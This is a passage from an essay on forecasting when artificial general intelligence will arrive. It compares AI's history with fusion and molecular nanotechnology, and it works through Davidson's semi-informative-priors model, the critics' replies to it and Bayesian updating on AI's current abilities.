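Another version of the argument is about the people, some of whom have made claims about both nanotechnology and AI. Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, recalls the nanotechnology craze and warns readers not to "get tricked again by Silicon Valley's magical thinking". Minsky, an AI researcher, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and called its thinking "technically sound". Yudkowsky has predicted disaster from both technologies. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Adam Becker's critical book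 about Silicon Valley's hopes for the future opens with Yudkowsky. Jones spoke at a 2005 gathering of Drexler's admirers, most of whom expected both nanotechnology and superhuman machines.

This record is a reason to give less weight to these people's confidence. They found a technical argument convincing but underestimated how hard the work would be, and they may be making the same mistake again. The record might also be evidence that they are drawn to dramatic futures in general.

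But this argument can't show that AGI is far off. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil forecast "full molecular nanotechnology" for around 2025 and superhuman AI for 2029. The nanotechnology forecast failed. The AI forecast may fail too, but even Jones, who has written a book against this way of thinking, says that "no-one can doubt the huge progress" in AI. The two forecasts have gone very differently, so Kurzweil's mistake about nanotechnology was a poor guide to progress in AI. The argument also doesn't apply to forecasters who never promoted nanotechnology, who presumably include most of the AI researchers in Grace's surveys.

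### Fusion

Fusion is a better test of what happens when governments fund a technology. Physicists worked out in the 1920s and 1930s that fusion powers the sun. According to Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, a false report of controlled fusion in 1951 convinced several countries that a race had begun. Those countries expected controlled fusion to come as quickly as nuclear fission had in the 1940s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades.

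By the 1970s, forecast dates for fusion depended on funding. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration reactor as early as 1990 with maximum funding and around 2005 with moderate funding. If budgets stayed roughly level, the planners expected no reactor at all. Budgets rose for a few years, then fell below even that level in real terms. So fusion is late partly because it never received the funding those dates assumed.

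A lack of money doesn't explain all of fusion's delays. ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, has had the backing of the European Union, the United States, China and four other partners since 2006. They planned to switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research is due to start in 2034, 18 years late, and the reactor won't run on full fusion fuel until 2039.

Meanwhile, experimental results have improved. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached ignition, meaning that the fuel released more energy (3.15 megajoules) than the lasers delivered to it (2.05 megajoules). Later experiments there have released more than 8 megajoules. However, the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid each time, so even the better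 experiments release only about 3% as much energy as the lasers draw. No fusion plant sells electricity yet.

Fusion is unfinished, though people often list it as a failed technology. The predictions about it failed, but physics permits it and researchers are still pursuing it. Nobody knows how long it takes, only that it takes more than the 71 years since 1955.

An average development time that includes unfinished technologies can only be a minimum. Suppose three technologies took 10, 20 and 30 years, and fusion has taken 70 so far. Leaving fusion out gives an average of 20 years, which is too short because it omits the slowest case. Counting fusion as something that never arrives assumes the answer. Including its 70 years so far gives an average of at least about 33 years. AGI and molecular nanotechnology are also unfinished, though 40 years in which hardly anyone worked on nanotechnology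 are weaker evidence of difficulty than 70 years of fusion experiments.

### Larger samples

Two technologies make a weak reference class. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment examined ten: AI, fusion, atomically precise manufacturing (also called molecular nanotechnology), lab-grown meat, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries and a programme to reverse ageing. They wanted to know when a research field becomes self-sustaining, or able to attract money and experts without depending on a few people or funders.

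Snodin says they usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches. For each year, they recorded whether 29 factors were present, such as a prestigious advocate or an early prototype. They judged that eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after 5 to 63 years, with a median of 18.

Kinniment dated AI's establishment to 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop brought its researchers together, and fusion's to 1955, when several countries admitted to having programmes. She was "at least somewhat uncertain" about the fusion date. Atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme never became established. Unlike the other eight, these two had no prototypes and faced resistance from mainstream scientists.

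That puts AI with fusion rather than with nanotechnology. That doesn't mean AGI is any closer, because a self-sustaining field can go on for decades without reaching its goal. AI and fusion became established within a year of each other, and although people now use AI products every day, fusion has yet to power a home.

Snodin also acknowledges problems with the sample. The same person judged both the factors and the establishment date for each field, and could have favoured years when several factors appeared together. The researchers probably knew the two failed ideas through futurist circles, where ambitious and disputed projects are common, so the 80% success rate isn't a base rate for technology in general. According to the project's *Overview*, they also collected data on reusable spacecraft but left it out because most of the development happened outside universities. Most AI development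 today also happens outside universities, and the project's AI data stop in 1974.

A much longer list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one in 2002, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. Their wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

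This is the best of these base rates, because the authors wrote the list before anyone knew the outcomes. It suggests roughly halving the probability that confident futurists give. But most of the 100 items were far more modest than AGI, and a technology that missed a deadline in 2000 may still arrive.

The list also shows how much the choice of examples affects the apparent success rate. The book's lowest-rated forecasts included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. The highest-rated were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Someone who remembered only one of these groups would put the success rate near zero or near 100%, depending on the group.

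The date of the list also matters. In the mid-1990s RNA treatments had deadly side effects in animals, and many people thought the field was a dead end. Two scientists kept working on them for about a decade and solved the problem in 2005. Someone listing overhyped technologies in 2000 could reasonably have included RNA treatments, even though they would be considered a great success by 2021.

### How AI compares

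| | AI | Fusion | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Very large, mostly from companies | Governments for decades, recently private investors too | Very little for Drexler's goal |
| Measured progress | Fast on many tests, but nobody knows how far away AGI is | Steady gains towards a known target | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Working products | Many | No power plants | No assemblers |
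| Known obstacles | Researchers disagree about what is missing | Sustaining the reaction, durable materials, making fuel | Jostling and sticky molecules, scaling up |

AI is ahead of nanotechnology and fusion on money and products, which counts against grouping the three together. But fusion researchers have a measurable goal, which AI researchers lack for AGI. A fusion reactor has to produce more energy than it uses, and anyone can check how close it is.

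The most important difference may be that AI can be sold before it is fully developed. A fusion reactor that produces 90% of the energy it needs is worthless to an electricity company, so governments have to keep paying until it works. A chatbot that can do a tenth of someone's job is already worth buying, and the income helps to pay for a better one. Chipmakers could also sell each generation of chips, and Jones points out that after decades of small improvements they now work at the nanoscale too. Developers of Drexler's assemblers would have had nothing to sell before the last step.

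A sceptic can reply that technologies have disappointed before despite progress and funding. Fusion had both and is still decades behind its early predicted dates. The US nanotechnology programme had billions of dollars and published plenty of results, but it didn't produce an assembler. The chip example can also support the sceptic, because chipmakers reached the nanoscale by building what customers would pay for, which was nothing like the machines Drexler wanted. AI companies could likewise make a great deal of money from systems that never amount to AGI.

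That is a serious point, and it applies more to AGI than to AI in general. The history of nanotechnology also suggests how people might miss such an outcome, since the word stayed in use because it came to mean something easier. Becker complains that the meaning of "AGI" is already changing in the same way, and Jones agrees that the definitions are slippery. But the reply gives no reason to think that paying customers and rapid progress are as common among failures as among successes. Unless they are, having both should still raise the estimate for AI above that for a technology with neither.

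## How much should decades of failure lower the forecast?

Fusion, molecular nanotechnology and AGI are all still unfinished after decades. To discount a forecast for this record, a forecaster needs a rule for how much each failed year should lower the chance of success in later years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) develops such a rule.

The prior is the probability you could reasonably assign to AGI if you had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest. Each year you would learn how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that AGI still didn't exist, but you would hear nothing about what AI could do.

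### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

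Attempts to build AGI had failed for 64 years by 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing every year through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

The same rule gives odds that are too high for 1956. With no record at all, only the two imaginary results count, so the researchers who founded the field should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year. The 64 failures lower the estimate a lot, but it started so high that 20% is still too much.

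The rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, however long an attempt lasts. Counting attempts by month instead of by year raises the chance of AGI within the first ten years from 91% to 99%.

People use a version of this rule whenever they say that something has gone on for seventy years and will probably go on for another seventy. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for one more month. The rule doesn't use our knowledge that most buildings last much longer.

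### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule and lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | What it sets | Laplace's rule | Davidson's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial | The unit of effort that may produce AGI | One year | One year, at first |
| First-trial probability | The chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 |
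| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 1 |

Write the first-trial probability as 1/*N*. With one virtual success, *n* failed years lower the chance for the next year from 1/*N* to 1/(*N* + *n*), so each failure adds one to the bottom of the fraction. Multiplying the chances of failure for the next *k* years produces another chain that cancels. The chance of AGI within those *k* years is

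*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

The table applies this formula to a period of 16 years, the time from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036.

| First-trial probability | Chance within 16 years, no failures yet | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/10 | 64% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Decades of failure should lower a forecast sharply only if it started high. Laplace's forecast falls by almost four-fifths, while the forecast that began at 1/300 falls by about a sixth. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years, so someone who expected a wait that long learns little from 64 years of failure.

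Davidson illustrates the point with a traveller who sees no rain during ten days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller began by expecting rain every other day, their estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If they began by expecting rain once in fifty days, the estimate falls only from 1/50 to 1/60.

The formula also shows that the failures alone can't justify a very low forecast. After 64 failures, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls below 1% only if *N* exceeds about 1,500. A forecaster that sceptical must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 1,500 years, or must be relying on evidence outside the model.

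A sceptic could make the failures count for more by using fewer virtual successes. With half a virtual success the 4.2% becomes 3.6%, and with a tenth it becomes 1.6%. But Davidson thinks a tenth is too extreme, because fifty failures would then cut an initial chance of 1/100 a year to 1/600, even though fifty failures wouldn't be very surprising at the initial odds.

An earlier start date adds more failures. People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, and counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed attempt gives a forecast of about 0.2%. But technology barely changed for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as about 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

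AGI might also be impossible. If the forecaster gave that a 20% chance in 1956, the 64 failures raise the chance to 23%, and allowing for it lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The failures again matter more for someone who started out more optimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they raise the chance that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%, and the forecast drops from 18% to 5.9%.

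### Where 1/300 comes from

Nearly everything depends on the first-trial probability, and that comes from reference classes. Davidson uses four and calls all the resulting arguments "fairly weak".

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
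| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The figure for conjectures is based on the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. But building AGI isn't much like proving a theorem, and the old rate may not hold even for mathematics now that AI proves theorems too.

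The limit from transformative technologies assumes that technology has transformed society twice in history, and that such transformations are more likely when technology is advancing quickly. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so it should be less likely in a given year than a transformation of any kind.

We can check the whole method against the class of technologies that people were attempting in 2020. Suppose researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies. If the model gave each a high chance, it would predict a stream of revolutions that nobody expects. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to arrive in a decade, and he bases the limit of 1/100 on this. His reasoning is close to the hype sceptic's point that researchers promise more revolutions than they deliver.

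The goals of serious research fields matter most. Davidson lists 11 such goals that were achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes these successes, which include nuclear power, antibiotics, the periodic table, the internet and the path from the first aeroplanes to the moon landing. The list contains only successes, and neither fusion power nor nanotechnology is on it.

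The completion times are also rough. The 148 years for steam power run from the first commercial engine in 1712 until steam supplied 80% of American power. By then people had been using steam engines for generations, so the figure overstates how long the invention took. The figure for flight is too short, because the count starts in 1900 and leaves out earlier attempts.

Davidson knows that the list omits failures. Taken at face value, the list suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. To allow for the missing failures, he divides the lower figure by three, which gives a conservative estimate of 1/300. So his central forecast already includes a discount for failed technologies, but he chose its size by judgment rather than by counting failures.

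### Putting the failures back

An invented example shows how large such a discount might be. If half of all projects succeed within 75 years, as in the list of 11 successes, then *N* is 76. After 64 failed years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/155, or about 10%.

Suppose the sample also included 11 projects that were still unfinished after 75 years. Fusion is nearly that old. About half of the original 11 projects had succeeded by then, so the success rate at 75 years would fall from a half to a quarter. The formula gives a 25% chance within 75 years when *N* is 226, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 16/305, or about 5%.

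One failure for every success therefore halves the forecast. With three failures for every success, *N* is 526 and the forecast is 2.6%. Nobody knows the true ratio, because nobody has compiled a list of serious research goals chosen without regard to how they turned out. But even a pessimistic ratio leaves the forecast well above zero. To get from 10% to 0.1%, a sceptic would need about a hundred failures for every success, all in serious, sustained research fields. Drexler's assemblers would barely qualify, because hardly anyone worked on them.

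### Counting effort instead of years

So far every year has counted equally, although far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial in two other ways.

In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Judging by publications, the field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Trials therefore accumulated faster in AI than in a typical field, which raises the forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

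In the other version, each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system counts as a trial. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and developers were spending much more on it. Davidson expected both trends to continue, which raises the forecast to 15%. He took the projections partly from a draft of Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Better algorithms, which Cotra underestimated, don't count as trials here.

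Measuring effort this way also gives failure more weight, because researchers have already run so many trials. When trials are measured in researcher-years, switching to half a virtual success cuts the high estimate from 15% to about 9%.

To get his final estimate, Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given the highest probability to AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the central forecast at 10% in about 2044 and at 50% only after 2100. Prediction markets now put AGI in the 2030s, but those forecasts reflect evidence about AI's abilities that Davidson deliberately left out.

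### What the critics said

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Robin Hanson reviewed the report. Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Using the ancient ambitions would lower the forecast a great deal, though people have since flown to the moon. Davidson argues that the model can handle a goal like alchemy if the forecaster uses an earlier start date, a higher probability that the goal is impossible and a realistic count of the few people still working on it.

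Hájek and Strasser also connected the number of virtual successes to the reference class problem. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, we could be confident of its difficulty, and a few decades of failure should barely change our minds, so we should use more virtual successes. But AGI fits several classes that differ widely, which calls for fewer.

A more basic objection is that the chance of success can't be the same every year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too much had to come first. In reply, Davidson tried a model in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, as in the simple model with *N* = 300. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred, because the model assigns less probability to the early years and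 more to later ones.

This works only if we don't know how many breakthroughs are left. Suppose we knew that three were still missing after 64 years of attempts, and that progress on one wouldn't change our estimates for the others. Even with Laplace's optimistic starting point, the chance of getting all three would be 0.8% by 2036, rising to 22% by 2120. I think this is the best argument for a very low forecast, but it needs evidence about what AI lacks, which the history of failed promises can't provide. It also assumes the breakthroughs are unrelated, so solving 997 problems out of a thousand wouldn't raise the estimated chance of solving the last three.

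Another worry is double counting. Davidson chose 1/300 in 2021, knowing that AGI hadn't arrived. If that knowledge made him choose a lower number, lowering it again for the same 64 failures counts them twice. He has accepted that this may have happened and that it would make his range too cautious. But the effect is small, because even if 1/300 already accounted for all the failures, the yearly forecast for 2036 would be 5.1% instead of 4.2%.

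### Updating on what AI can do

If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, with ten left until the end of 2036. The yearly version of the model then gives 10/379, or 2.6%. Most of the drop from 4.2% comes from having fewer years left. The forecast for the sixteen years after 2026 would still be 4.2%, so six more years without AGI hardly change it.

This 2.6% leaves out everything AI has done since 1956. When Davidson wrote, that evidence lowered the forecast for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. AI can do much more now, so evidence of its abilities may raise the forecast instead.

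Bayes' rule gives a way to include such evidence. A probability of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. Suppose that AI as capable as today's is ten times as likely to exist if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 37, which is a probability of 21%. The table repeats this calculation for the three starting points used above and for weaker and stronger evidence, using invented ratios throughout.

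| Starting point | Prior for AGI by 2036 | Evidence 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely | 30 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only (*N* = 76) | 6.5% | 17% | 41% | 67% |
| Equal successes and failures (*N* = 226) | 3.3% | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| Davidson's choice (*N* = 300) | 2.6% | 8% | 21% | 45% |

Including the failed technologies roughly halves the odds, so evidence twice as strong cancels the effect. Whether the likelihood ratio for the evidence is 3 or 30 changes the forecast much more than whether fusion is counted.

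To choose a ratio, a forecaster must estimate how likely AI would be to look the way it does now if AGI were still more than ten years away. A sceptic can say this is quite likely, since AI has met impressive benchmarks before without coming close to AGI, and it hasn't yet had much effect on GDP or employment. Someone with short timelines will point to the speed and breadth of recent progress, which most forecasters didn't expect. Neither side can settle the ratio by looking at other technologies.

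Forecasters can easily make the ratio too high by treating each achievement as separate evidence. If they multiply the odds by three for each of mathematics, programming and scientific research, they raise the odds by a factor of 27. But one improvement in the underlying models could have produced all three achievements, in which case the right factor may be closer to three.
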